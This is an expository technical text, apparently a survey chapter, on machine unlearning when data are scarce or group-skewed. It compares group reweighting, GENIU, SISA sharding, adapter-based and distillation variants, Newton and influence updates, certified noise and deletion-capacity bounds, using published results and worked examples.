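De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, cite research suggesting that wealthier and more educated people are more likely to request deletion. They tested the case where all requests come from one group, defined by a label and an attribute of the person or the image background. The groups were blond men in CelebA (celebrity photographs, with the task of recognising blond hair), African Americans aged 20 to 29 in FairFace (with the task of estimating age), and waterbirds on a land background in Waterbirds. They started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, deleted half or 90% of the group's images and retrained. The table gives the percentage of the group's test images that each model classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

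| Dataset, share of group deleted | Original | Retrained | Retrained with reweighting | MIU with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 50% | 40.6 | 34.4 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| CelebA, 90% | 41.1 | 25.4 | 35.9 | 34.3 |
| FairFace, 50% | 71.2 | 58.7 | 69.6 | 70.3 |
| FairFace, 90% | 69.0 | 37.1 | 53.9 | 63.5 |
| Waterbirds, 50% | 56.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Waterbirds, 90% | 55.9 | 41.7 | 43.0 | 45.0 |

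Overall accuracy again reflects little of the damage. On CelebA, it was 95.9% before and after retraining, even when accuracy on blond men fell by 16 points. The largest overall drop in these experiments was about 2 points, on Waterbirds.

Reweighting means sampling the remaining examples of a depleted group more often during retraining. If group $g$ had $n_g$ examples before the deletion and has $n'_g$ left, each of its examples gets the weight

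$$\alpha_g = \frac{n_g}{n'_g}$$

and the chance of drawing an example is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. In the case of the 10,000 scans, each of the 20 remaining scans with the disease gets a weight of 2 and every other scan a weight of 1. The disease then makes up 0.4% of what the model sees, as it did before. De Min and colleagues call this exact unlearning. Strictly speaking, the weights depend on how many examples each group lost, so the new model is not entirely independent of the forget set.

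Reweighting works well when a group's share of the data has shrunk but it still has plenty of examples. African American faces aged 20 to 29 are one of the larger groups in FairFace, yet retraining without 90% of them nearly halved the model's accuracy on the group. With so few of these examples left, the model presumably learned to predict other ages for African American faces. After the 50% deletion, reweighting recovered 10.9 of the 12.5 points lost. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, accuracy on the affected group fell from 59.3% to 50.8%, and reweighting raised it to 58.8%.

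Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, with 56 in the smallest group. Reweighting recovered 2.2 of the 7.2 points lost after the 50% deletion, and 1.3 of the 14.2 points lost after the 90% deletion, which left about six images in that group. De Min and colleagues explain that the network overfits when it sees the same few images repeatedly.

De Min and colleagues also tried group-DRO, a training method that gives more weight to groups with high error. After the 50% deletion, it reached 83.1% accuracy on the Waterbirds group and 63.1% on blond men, far above the original models. On FairFace it did worse than plain retraining, both on the group and overall. They prefer reweighting because they want to preserve the original model's behaviour, and because group-DRO can raise accuracy on the deleted images, which makes unlearning harder to judge. Someone who mainly wants good predictions for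 a small group might still choose group-DRO.

MIU (Mutual Information-aware Machine Unlearning) edits the trained model instead of retraining it. Mutual information here measures how much the network's internal features reveal about an image's group. MIU lowers it on the forget set, which weakens the link between those images and both their label and their personal attribute. It alternates these steps with ordinary training on the reweighted remaining data, using a penalty that keeps the mutual information close to its value in the original model to protect the other groups.

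Much of MIU's success seems to come from the reweighting. After the 50% deletion, MIU reached 41.3% on blond men with reweighting and 36.3% without it. SCRUB, an older method, reached 43.0% with the same reweighting, and on FairFace it tied with MIU at about 70%.

MIU's best-looking result came after the 90% deletion on FairFace, where it beat reweighted retraining by almost 10 points on the group. But it also classified 67% of the deleted images correctly, against 54% for the retrained model, so the edited model may still retain some of what it learned from them. The membership inference attack cannot show whether it does, because the attack labelled more than 97% of the deleted images as training data even for models that were never trained on them. MIU also needs group labels and the full remaining data.

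An earlier study, *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023), found much less damage after deleting half of one group from three tables of personal records, used to predict income, bank customers' decisions and reoffending. Accuracy changed by less than 5%, and retraining barely altered the gaps between groups. When the people most likely to request deletion shared the same shards, sharded training gave the most equal rates of favourable predictions in nine of ten comparisons.

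The 2023 study's results probably differ from De Min and colleagues' for several reasons. The study deleted people's records by sex, race or age alone, so a group lost favourable and unfavourable outcomes in nearly equal proportion. It also reported overall accuracy rather than accuracy for each group. The researchers excluded small datasets, so their results are weak evidence about groups with only a few dozen members.

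Forgetting an entire group can also affect other groups. Haruna (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, tested three ways of making CLIP, a model that matches images with text, forget young women. Performance consistently shifted to old women. In one example, the edited model labelled a young woman's face as an old woman's, so some of the apparent improvement for old women may come from the model using that label more often.

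### When the largest class has to go

Deleting a very common class creates the opposite problem, because all the remaining classes may be small. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *GENIU*, with the added restriction that the engineer can't access the original data during unlearning. In their main experiments, one class kept all its images, the other nine kept 10% each, and the model had to forget the large class. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, that left 6,000 images of one class and 600 of each of the others.

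Some earlier methods ask the finished classifier to guide the creation of artificial examples. When one class dominates the training data, the results tend to resemble that class. In a test with handwritten digits where 9 was the common class, an artificial 3 looked more like a 9. GENIU avoids this by preparing its stand-ins while the original model is still training:

1. It adjusts a random noise image for each class until the classifier assigns the image to that class.
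2. It trains a generator to turn each noise image into something close to a real example, choosing the example of that class about which the classifier is least certain.
3. It stores the noise images and the generator, so that the original data are no longer needed.

To unlearn, GENIU generates one stand-in $x'_k$ for each class $k$ and adjusts the model to minimise

$$\sum_{k\ \text{kept}} \ell(x'_k) + \sum_{k\ \text{forgotten}} \frac{1}{\ell(x'_k)}$$

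where $\ell$ is the model's error on a stand-in. The second term shrinks as the error on the forgotten class grows. Doing both at once is meant to stop the model from losing most of its knowledge before any repair begins.

The rival method UNSIR first damages the model with noise designed to produce large errors on the forgotten class, mixed with some real images of the other classes. It then repairs the model with real images. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on the remaining Fashion-MNIST classes.

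| Images kept per remaining class | Retrained | UNSIR | GENIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (10%) | 81.6 | 30.0 | 77.1 |
| 1,200 (20%) | 86.9 | 78.7 | 75.1 |
| 2,400 (40%) | 90.1 | 87.4 | 77.1 |

UNSIR overtakes GENIU between 600 and 1,200 images per class. Its repair stage improves as more real images become available, while GENIU uses one artificial image per class however large the original dataset was. Using five per class raised GENIU's accuracy from 77.1% to 80.0% in the smallest setting, but using twelve gave no improvement over one. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety.

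Retraining with 600 images per class still reached 81.6%, so almost all of the loss behind UNSIR's 30.0% comes from the method, not from a shortage of data. GENIU also scores well below retraining on harder images, with 49.5% against 63.5% on CIFAR-10.

The stand-ins account for most of GENIU's advantage. When the researchers kept them but used separate damage and repair stages, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 75.8%, close to the full method's 77.1%. With stand-ins made after training, it was only 41.6%, even with the combined adjustment. GENIU therefore has to be set up before the first deletion request arrives, and it cannot help a model trained without it. The generator also learns from real examples of every class, including the one to be forgotten, so its owner would have to delete or replace it too.

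## Splitting the data into shards

Sharded training, like GENIU, has to be in place before the first deletion request. The owner trains several models, each on its own part of the data, so that a deletion affects only one of them. Exact unlearning then takes much less computation than full retraining, but every model learns from a smaller dataset. If the original dataset was already small, splitting it can lower accuracy more than the deletions do.

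The best-known version is SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training), which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Machine Unlearning*. It has four steps:

1. The owner divides the $N$ training examples into $S$ shards that do not overlap, and divides each shard into $R$ slices.
2. A separate model trains on each shard. It starts with the first slice, continues on the first two together, and so on until it has used the whole shard. Before adding each slice, the owner saves a copy of the model, known as a checkpoint.
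3. To classify a new example, all $S$ models make a prediction and the most common answer wins. Alternatively, the owner averages the probabilities that the models give to each class.
4. When someone requests a deletion, the owner finds the shard and slice that contain the example, goes back to the last checkpoint from before that slice, and retrains that one model without the example.

The models never exchange information, so those trained on other shards contain no trace of the deleted example. The result has the same distribution as sharded training that never used the example, which makes this exact unlearning. However, a single model trained on all the remaining data may be considerably more accurate.

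For one request, the owner retrains on about $N/S$ examples instead of $N$, and slicing reduces the average work by up to another third. If $K$ random requests arrive together, the expected number of examples to retrain on is

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right)-K$$

With 20 shards and 60 requests, the first term is 95% of $N$, because almost every shard has lost at least one example. Bourtoule and colleagues accordingly found that sharding saves time only when there are fewer than about three requests per shard. An owner who expects many requests therefore needs many shards, which leaves each model with fewer examples to train on.

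### How sharding makes data scarce

Suppose a dataset has 2,000 images in 100 classes. An even split over 20 shards gives each model one image per class. If someone deletes one of those images, the model has no example of that class and can't learn to predict it. After 200 random deletions, each model is missing ten classes on average. A random split is worse from the start because each model would get no images from about 36 of the 100 classes on average.

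Combining the models recovers some of the lost accuracy because their random errors partly cancel. For least squares, the earlier formula shows how much. A single model with $p$ parameters and $n$ examples has an excess risk of $p/(n-p-1)$. If $S$ models each train on $n/S$ examples and the owner averages their predictions, the excess risk is

$$\frac{1}{S}\cdot\frac{p}{n/S-p-1}=\frac{p}{n-S(p+1)}$$

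as long as each shard has at least $p+2$ examples. One model uses up $p+1$ examples before it starts to average out the noise, and $S$ models use up $S$ times as many. Let $p = 20$. With 1,000 examples, splitting the data into four shards only raises the excess risk from 0.020 to 0.022. With 100 examples, it raises the risk from 0.25 to 1.25.

Deletions also do more damage when the data is sharded. Deleting three examples from the same shard of 25 raises the excess risk from 1.25 to 2.19. Without sharding, deleting three of the 100 examples raises it only from 0.253 to 0.263.

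An owner with so little data has hardly any reason to use shards. The clinic with 45 scans can retrain a single model quickly, so splitting the scans would lower accuracy and save almost no time. Sharding makes more sense when the dataset is large but some of its classes are small, or when training takes a lot of compute even on a small dataset.

### The original experiments

Bourtoule and colleagues first tested SISA on three simple tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and shopping records (Purchase). With 20 shards of 50 slices each, accuracy fell by less than 2 points on Purchase and SVHN. Retraining was 4.63 times as fast on Purchase with 8 deletion requests and 2.45 times as fast on SVHN with 18. With more than 20 shards, accuracy on the simple tasks fell by more than 5 points.

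ImageNet was much harder. An unsharded network reached 92.87% top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. SISA with label voting scored 16.14 points lower on average, and averaging the predicted probabilities reduced the gap to 11.77 points. Averaging helps here because a vote discards each model's second and third choices. Averaging helped much less with top-1 accuracy, which counts only the best guess. The gap was 18.76 points with voting, and averaging reduced it by only 1.68 points.

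The number of examples per class seems to explain much of the difference between the tasks. Splitting the data into 20 shards leaves about 6,000 examples per class in each shard for Purchase and about 3,000 for SVHN, but only 64 for ImageNet. ImageNet's pictures are also larger and more varied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having few examples per class. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against the number of examples per class and found that accuracy was lower when there were fewer examples. Slicing, by contrast, did not lower accuracy on SVHN or Purchase as long as they adjusted the number of passes through the data to keep total training time the same.

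SISA still did better than a single model trained on one shard, so combining the models helped. Different architectures or training settings might have recovered more accuracy. All the shard models used the same ones, and Bourtoule and colleagues note that models usually gain more from being combined when they differ. They also warn that settings chosen for the full dataset may not suit a shard.

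Pretraining substantially reduced the accuracy lost to sharding. Bourtoule and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and adapted it to CIFAR-100, split into ten shards with about 50 images per class in each. Top-1 accuracy was about 4 percentage points lower than without shards, and top-5 accuracy was less than 1 point lower.

S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, also split CIFAR-100 into ten shards, but they describe no pretraining. Their sharded models reached only about 21% accuracy, which they attribute to each shard having just 50 images per class. They give no unsharded score for CIFAR-100, but the unsharded ResNet18 that Cadet and colleagues trained on it reached 56%. The split therefore probably lowered accuracy a great deal, although the two studies used different training recipes.

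### Adapters and small language datasets

Pretraining also lets the owner train only a small part of each model. In *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP*, Bannihatti Kumar, Gangadharaiah and Roth (2022) kept the parameters of BERT, a pretrained language model, fixed and trained adapters, which are small layers added to the network, for each shard. The adapters amount to only 1–5% of the model's parameters, so the owner can store a checkpoint for every slice without saving the whole network each time. If the pretraining data did not include the deleted examples, retraining the affected adapter is still exact unlearning.

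For each of three language datasets, the experiment used 60,000 examples, kept a fifth for testing, and divided the rest into five shards, which gave each adapter nearly 10,000 training examples. The table compares the sharded adapters with an unsharded baseline after 16 random deletion requests.

| Task | Unsharded accuracy | Sharded accuracy | Unsharded retraining | Sharded retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
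| Sentiment of film reviews | 93% | 92% | 1,580 s | 147 s |
| Spotting duplicate questions | 82% | 80% | 1,750 s | 145 s |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 75% | 70% | 1,868 s | 145 s |

These timings show a speedup of 11 to 13 times, although Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues describe it as 100 times. They also tried training only new layers at the end of BERT, which took even less computation but gave accuracy 20 to 30 points lower than adapters did. Training fewer parameters helps with a small dataset only if the fixed part of the network already produces the right features.

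The adapters did much worse with less data. When Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues used only a portion of each training set, still divided into five shards but now with 16 slices per shard, the sharded adapters fell well behind ordinary BERT trained on the same portion. They call this one of SISA's major drawbacks when data are scarce. They say the model overfits each slice because it goes over the slice several times before saving a checkpoint, so it learns the peculiarities of those few examples instead of the general pattern.

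They did not test this hypothesis. Five shards of 16 slices divide the data into 80 pieces, so each slice has only 600 examples when all 48,000 are used, and would have 60 if a tenth were used. Overfitting at that size is plausible. But each adapter also trains on a fifth of an already small dataset, which would lower its accuracy even without slicing. Running five shards without slices, and one shard with 16 slices, would have separated the two effects. Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that slicing is harmless does not settle the question, because it comes from SVHN and Purchase, which have hundreds of thousands of examples.

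### Rare classes and outvoted models

Koch and Soll (2023), in *No Matter How You Slice It*, concluded that unlearning with SISA reduces performance on minority classes. One possible reason is that some models have no examples of a minority class and so will not vote for it. If the 10,000 scans in the earlier example, 40 of which show a disease, are split at random into 20 shards, each model gets two cases of the disease on average, but two or three models get none. If 20 patients with the disease then withdraw their consent, about seven models have no cases.

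A majority requires 11 votes, so after the withdrawals 11 of the 13 models trained on cases of the disease must recognise it. If each does so 70% of the time, independently, the group recognises only 20% of cases. Before the withdrawals, when about 17 models had been trained on such cases, the same assumption gives 78%. In practice the models' mistakes would overlap, so these figures are only illustrative. The 20% figure is also optimistic in one respect, since a model that has lost half its cases is unlikely to stay at 70%.

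Dividing the 40 cases evenly, two to a shard, would delay the problem, but twenty random withdrawals among those patients would still leave about five models without a case. Averaging probabilities instead of counting votes would let a few confident models offset several uncertain ones, but models trained on no cases of the disease would still lower the average.

An owner who can predict which people will request deletion can also put those people's data in the same few shards. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated this by assigning SVHN images to three imaginary countries, one of which had a deletion rate ten times that of the largest. Their procedure produced 19 shards of unequal size and concentrated the data most likely to be deleted in the small ones. This reduced the expected amount of retraining, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for equal shards.

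This arrangement could be especially harmful if the people likely to request deletion also belong to a rare class. Most examples of the class would then sit in a few small shards, and the models trained on the other shards would outvote the models trained on these. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that grouping people this way may make predictions less fair. However, Zhang and colleagues' study of personal records found that rates of favourable predictions were most equal when likely requesters shared shards.

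Zhang and colleagues also describe a way to save retraining time without concentrating a group in one shard. The owner places the examples most likely to be deleted in the last slices of every shard, so that retraining can start from a late checkpoint. When Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues simulated deletion requests that fell mostly in late slices, retraining time stayed nearly constant as the number of requests grew.

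Requests to remove an entire class call for a different layout. If a class is spread evenly over the slices of a shard, removing it means retraining from the first slice. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proposes giving each class its own slice and recording where it is. Keeping a class together also avoids spreading its examples too thinly to learn from. However, the network then learns the classes one after another and may forget the early ones, so the method adds replay, which mixes examples from earlier slices into later training.

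### Sharing between shards

Isolation guarantees clean deletion but prevents the models from learning from each other's examples. In *SAFE*, Dukler, Bowman and colleagues (2023) relax this isolation with a shard graph, which specifies which other shards' data each model may use. An example can then influence several models, so deleting it requires retraining all of them. The unlearning remains exact because the owner knows which models used the example. Like Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, they keep a large pretrained network fixed and train small adapters, so each retraining takes little compute.

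Retraining grows quickly as models borrow more shards. In the example of 2,000 images, suppose each of the 20 models also uses one other shard, and each shard has one borrower. Each model then trains on two images per class instead of one, but a deletion affects two models and requires retraining on 400 images in total instead of 100. If each model borrows three shards, it has four images per class, and a deletion requires retraining on 1,600. In general, using $c$ shards per model multiplies the retraining by $c^2$.

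Five ordinary shards would also provide four images per class, with only 400 images to retrain on. Borrowing is therefore worthwhile only if it has an advantage over using larger shards. One possible advantage is being able to choose shards whose examples are particularly useful to each other. Another is that combining 20 overlapping models may give better predictions than combining five separate ones.

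In the supplement to *SAFE* (2023), Dukler and colleagues compare their method with SISA at eight settings from 2 to 256 shards. SAFE was more accurate on average at every setting. Part of its advantage comes from prototypes, which are class averages like those in the nearest-centroid classifier and are easy to update after a deletion. Even without prototypes, SAFE led by as much as 10–30% with 64 or more shards, where ordinary SISA models have very little data. The comparison favours SAFE somewhat, because at the same number of shards each deletion affects more of its models.

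In IDSISA, models share predictions instead of data. When a model has to retrain, half of its training signal comes from the correct labels and half from the averaged predictions of the models that the deletion did not affect. This technique, called distillation, gives the retrained model some of what the others learned from their own shards. S K and colleagues also use a preliminary model to group similar examples in the same shard, so that a typical deletion request affects fewer shards.

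Distillation can reduce the accuracy lost to a deletion, but it leaves most of the gap that sharding had already created. On CIFAR-10 with ten shards, after a request to delete all cat images, IDSISA scored 83.1% on the test set and SISA 82.3%, compared with about 93.4% for an unsharded model retrained from scratch. Accuracy on the nine remaining classes fell by 0.8 points with IDSISA and by 1.6 with SISA.

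After the deletion, the models still labelled 18.6% of the cats correctly with SISA and 12.3% with IDSISA, which casts some doubt on the experiment. Accuracy on a fully deleted class should be close to zero. S K and colleagues treat 10%, the rate of random guessing, as the lowest score to expect, but both methods scored 0% on the deleted classes in their own CIFAR-100 experiment.

Distillation also complicates later deletion requests. Suppose the model for shard A is used to retrain the model for shard B, and someone later deletes an example from shard A. The deleted example may have influenced B through A's predictions, so the owner has to retrain both. If B has since been used to retrain a third model, the owner must retrain that one too. S K and colleagues record these links and prove that following them removes every model that depends on the deleted data, though in the worst case this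 means retraining the models for all the shards. They note that a distilled model does not have the same distribution as one retrained without distillation. They guarantee only that no deleted example enters the retraining, which is weaker than exact unlearning as defined earlier.

### Removing faulty sensor data

Deletion can also improve a sharded model when the deleted data are bad enough. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A SISA-based Machine Unlearning Framework*, trained networks to locate short circuits in the windings of a power transformer, a device that changes the voltage of an electricity supply. They simulated 48 faults, eight at each of six locations, and recorded the resulting currents. They then added electromagnetic interference to the recordings of one fault, as a failing sensor might, and compared the networks' accuracy before and after removing those recordings.

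| Shards | Faults per location in each shard | Accuracy with faulty data | Accuracy after removal | Retraining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 97.46% | 99.78% | 445 s |
| 2 | 4 | 95.69% | 99.05% | 222 s |
| 4 | 2 | 79.30% | 84.39% | 112 s |

Removing the corrupted recordings helped in every case, even with four shards, where the affected model had only one example left of a fault at that location. Liu and colleagues also corrupted the recordings of six faults, one at each location. Accuracy was then around 87%, and removing those recordings raised it to more than 97%, both with full retraining and with two shards.

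The drop at four shards is much larger than the gain from cleaning the data. Each 15-second recording yields many short training sequences, so the networks had plenty of sequences to learn from but few distinct faults. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to this lack of variety, which made it harder to distinguish faults on the high-voltage side from similar ones on the low-voltage side.

Putting faults of similar severity in the same shard probably made the problem worse, because each of the four models then trained on a narrow range of severities. A random split might have lowered accuracy less. The researchers grouped the faults this way because they assumed that events at one site would resemble each other, so a failing sensor would affect only one shard. Compared with a single model, four shards saved only five and a half minutes of retraining and lowered accuracy by 15 points.

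## One-step updates, added noise and the number of deletions a model can bear

Sharded training still requires the owner to retrain at least one model after a deletion. For simple models, a single formula can move the trained parameters most of the way to the values retraining would produce. The formula is most accurate when each example has little effect on the model, so it works worst on small datasets. Methods that certify the result also add random noise to the parameters, and small datasets need more noise.

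### Removing an example in one step

Training adjusts the parameters $w$ to minimise the total error on the training set $D$. Let $\ell(w;z)$ be the error on example $z$. Its gradient, $\nabla \ell$, lists how fast that error rises as each parameter increases. At the trained parameters $\hat w$, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, because otherwise a small change to $\hat w$ would lower the total error. Without the forget set $S$, the remaining gradients no longer add up to zero, so the minimum has moved.

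How far it has moved depends on the curvature of the error, described by a matrix of second derivatives, $\nabla^2 \ell$. On a shallow surface the minimum moves a long way. The Newton update treats the surface as a perfect bowl and jumps to the bottom:

$$w_{\text{Newton}} = \hat w + \Big(\sum_{z \in D \setminus S} \nabla^2 \ell(\hat w; z)\Big)^{-1} \sum_{z \in S} \nabla \ell(\hat w; z)$$

The influence-function update differs only in using the curvature of the whole training set:

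$$w_{\text{influence}} = \hat w + \Big(\sum_{z \in D} \nabla^2 \ell(\hat w; z)\Big)^{-1} \sum_{z \in S} \nabla \ell(\hat w; z)$$

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, use the Newton update. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, prefer the influence update because it is faster when requests arrive one after another. Inverting the curvature matrix of a model with $p$ parameters takes roughly $p^3$ operations. The Newton update needs a new inverse for every request, while the influence update reuses one inverse and takes about $p^2$ operations per deletion.

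Neither update needs the remaining data if the owner stored the curvature matrix during training. Without such information, the problem in Radić and colleagues' threshold example would apply to both updates.

The earlier class with scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 shows how the two updates differ. Deleting the 6, which is 2 above the average, should lower the average from 4 to 3.5. The Newton update divides this 2 by the four remaining examples and subtracts the result from the old average, which gives exactly 3.5. The influence update divides by all five examples instead and gives 3.6.

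For least squares, the difference has a simple form. Let $x$ be the inputs of the deleted example and $r$ the model's error on it. The influence update changes the weights by $-(X^\top X)^{-1}x\,r$. The Newton update replaces $X^\top X$ with $X^\top X - xx^\top$, and a standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives

$$(X^\top X - xx^\top)^{-1}x = \frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x}{1-h}, \qquad h = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x$$

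Here $h$ is the example's leverage, which also determines how much retraining raises the error on a deleted example. The least-squares error is quadratic in the weights, so the Newton update matches retraining exactly. The true change in the weights is therefore the influence estimate divided by $1-h$.

Since leverage averages $p/n$, the influence estimate for a model with 20 parameters is about 2% too small with 1,000 examples. With 40 examples, the true change is twice the estimate, so the influence update leaves half of the deleted example's effect in the model. After ten of the 40 examples are deleted, the average leverage is two thirds and the true change is three times the estimate.

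Most other models don't have a perfectly bowl-shaped error surface, so even the Newton update is approximate. Suppose a logistic regression with a single parameter estimates how often people answer yes to a question, and five of ten people said yes. If four of those five withdraw, retraining on the remaining six answers gives 17%, the Newton update 21% and the influence update 31%. If 500 of 1,000 people had said yes and four of those 500 withdrew, all three methods would give 49.8%.

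### Why certified methods add noise

An observer who knows the remaining data could retrain the model and compare its parameters with those produced by the update. Any difference would be evidence of a deletion. Under the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition, two fixed models that differ even slightly are completely distinguishable, so no finite $\varepsilon$ applies. Certified methods therefore add enough random noise to every parameter that the possible results of unlearning and retraining overlap.

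The noise has to be larger when the gap is larger. If the forget set has $f$ examples, retraining moves the parameters by at most an amount proportional to $f/n$. The Newton update misjudges the curvature by a similar proportion, so what remains of the gap is proportional to $f^2/n^2$. Sekhari and colleagues prove an upper limit $\gamma$ of this size on the gap, and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation

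$$\sigma = \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the noise in each parameter is typically almost five times the largest possible gap.

Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, show that this noise adds at most an amount proportional to $pf^4/(\varepsilon^2n^4)$ to the excess risk. With 20 parameters, ten deletions, $\varepsilon = 1$ and all constants set to 1, this bound is 0.0000002 for 1,000 examples and 0.08 for 40. A small dataset therefore lowers accuracy both because the retrained model is worse and because certification needs more noise. The clinic with 45 scans left can avoid adding noise by retraining, which is already exact.

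The model's owner can instead add the noise during the original training. Differential privacy guarantees that a model's distribution would hardly change if any one training example were different. If the guarantee is strong enough to cover groups of $f$ examples, the owner can ignore up to $f$ deletion requests and still meet the unlearning definition. However, the noise must hide the whole effect of those examples, of order $f/n$, rather than the much smaller gap left by a Newton update. The model also loses accuracy even if nobody requests a deletion.

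Huang and Canonne (2023) see an advantage in this approach despite the extra noise. In *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, they explain that the owner needs to keep only the model, not statistics or training data that could leak in a breach.

### Deletions chosen to do harm

Sekhari and colleagues introduced deletion capacity to measure how many examples a method can remove before the model becomes too inaccurate. It is the largest $f$ for which

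$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|S| \le f} F(w_S)\Big] - F^* \le \alpha$$

where $w_S$ is the model after unlearning $S$, $F$ is its expected error on new data, and $F^*$ is the lowest error the model class can reach. They set the limit $\alpha$ at 0.01. This is in units of the error function used in training, so it does not mean one percentage point of accuracy.

The maximum in the formula makes this a strict test, because it assumes that someone looks at the whole training set and chooses the $f$ deletions that do the most damage. Sekhari and colleagues illustrate the danger with coin flips. Suppose a model estimates a fair coin's chance of heads from 100 flips, 50 of them heads. Deleting ten flips at random leaves the estimate at 50% on average, but deleting ten heads lowers it to 44.4%. With 1,000 flips, half of them heads, deleting ten heads lowers it only to 49.5%.

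A better unlearning algorithm cannot do much about this. After the deletion, the remaining 90 flips look like they came from a slightly biased coin, and the definition requires the model to behave almost as if the deleted heads had never existed. Sekhari and colleagues use this idea to prove that, for some learning problems, every method's capacity is at most a fixed fraction of the dataset, even with access to all the remaining data.

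Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, bound the damage from worst-chosen deletions. They split the distance between the unlearned model and the best possible one into three parts:

1. The unlearned model may differ from the retrained one, because of added noise or an incomplete update.
2. The retrained model differs from the original by at most an amount proportional to $f/n$, whichever examples are deleted.
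3. The original model differs from the best possible one because it learned from a limited sample. The square of this distance averages at most an amount proportional to $1/n$.

Excess risk grows with the square of the distance, so the second and third parts contribute at most

$$C\left(\frac{1}{n} + \left(\frac{f}{n}\right)^2\right)$$

where $C$ depends on how steep and how curved the error function is. The first term is the ordinary cost of having few examples, and the second is the cost of harmful deletions. The second term overtakes the first once $f$ exceeds $\sqrt n$, which is 10 deletions out of 100 or 100 out of 10,000. A small dataset can lose a larger share of its examples before this happens, but only because its sampling error is so large to begin with.

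The first published proof of the bound contained a mistake. It treated the slope of the expected error on new data as zero at the parameters that minimise the training error, which is generally untrue. Allouah and colleagues have since corrected the proof, and the resulting bound has the same two terms with different constants. Regehr and colleagues, who were among those who found the mistake, derive the same rate by a similar argument.

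### How many deletions each method allows

The next table applies the published rates with $\alpha = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 1$, and all constants and logarithms set to 1. The numbers are useful for comparing methods but do not predict how many deletions a real model could tolerate.

| Method | Approximate capacity | $n=100$, $p=100$ | $n=10{,}000$, $p=100$ | $n=10{,}000$, $p=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
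| Private model that ignores requests | $n\sqrt{\alpha\varepsilon/p}$ | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Newton update, original analysis | $n\min\{\alpha,\ \sqrt\alpha\,(\varepsilon/p)^{1/4}\}$ | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Newton update, sharper analysis | $n\min\{\sqrt\alpha,\ (\alpha\varepsilon^2/p)^{1/4}\}$ | 10 | 1,000 | 316 |
| Noisy risk minimisation | $n\sqrt\alpha$ | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first row gives Huang and Canonne's result as Allouah and colleagues restate it for a slightly different measure of closeness. Huang and Canonne also prove that no method that ignores the requests can do better in general. For error functions that may be flat in some directions, their result has $\alpha$ in place of $\sqrt\alpha$, which reduces the 100 deletions in the middle column to 10.

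Sekhari and colleagues showed that the Newton update's capacity falls with $p^{1/4}$, compared with $p^{1/2}$ for a private model. But with only 100 parameters, a term proportional to $f/n$ in their error bound cancels this advantage. Regehr and colleagues replace that term with the smaller $1/n + (f/n)^2$, which gives the third row. The same algorithm can therefore safely delete ten times as many examples as the first bound implied.

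Noisy risk minimisation, the method that Allouah and colleagues analyse, starts from the trained model and continues training on all the remaining data until it is very close to the new minimum. It then adds a fixed total amount of noise, divided among the parameters. With more parameters, each gets less noise, so the training has to end closer to the minimum to keep the guarantee. This takes relatively few extra steps, so a larger model makes unlearning slower without reducing its deletion capacity. The Newton update cannot reduce its distance from the new minimum, and it must add the same amount of noise to each parameter however many there are.

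This method needs all the remaining data, while a Newton update needs only the stored curvature matrix. The method also has no accuracy advantage over retraining, for which Regehr and colleagues prove the same rate of $1/n + (f/n)^2$. It is faster than retraining, but that matters little when the dataset is small.

Regehr and colleagues also asked whether any certified method could be more accurate than retraining in the worst case. They found that the lowest achievable excess risk is roughly

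$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(\frac{f}{n}\right)^2 e^{-2\varepsilon/(p+2)}$$

With 100 parameters and $\varepsilon = 1$, the exponential factor reduces the second term by only 2%. Reducing it tenfold would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 117, which is useless as a privacy guarantee because it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of $e^{117}$. Retraining is therefore close to optimal for any meaningful $\varepsilon$, unless the model has only a few parameters.

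After a deletion request, the method for reaching this limit usually returns a model close to the original. That model's extra accuracy comes from information that the deletion was supposed to remove. To make this hard to detect, the method occasionally returns a random model when no deletion has been requested. It draws this random model from a region wide enough to include every original model that a permitted deletion could have started from.

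### What the assumptions exclude

These capacities may not apply to a dataset as small as the clinic's. Allouah and colleagues require $n$ to be at least of order $1/\alpha$, because otherwise the sampling error alone exceeds the limit. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and constants of 1, that means at least 100 examples. At 100 examples the $1/n$ term already equals the limit, so the 10 deletions in the table's first column are only an order-of-magnitude estimate. With the clinic's 60 scans, the $1/n$ term is 0.017, so the bound allows no deletions. With a limit of 0.05, it would allow ten.

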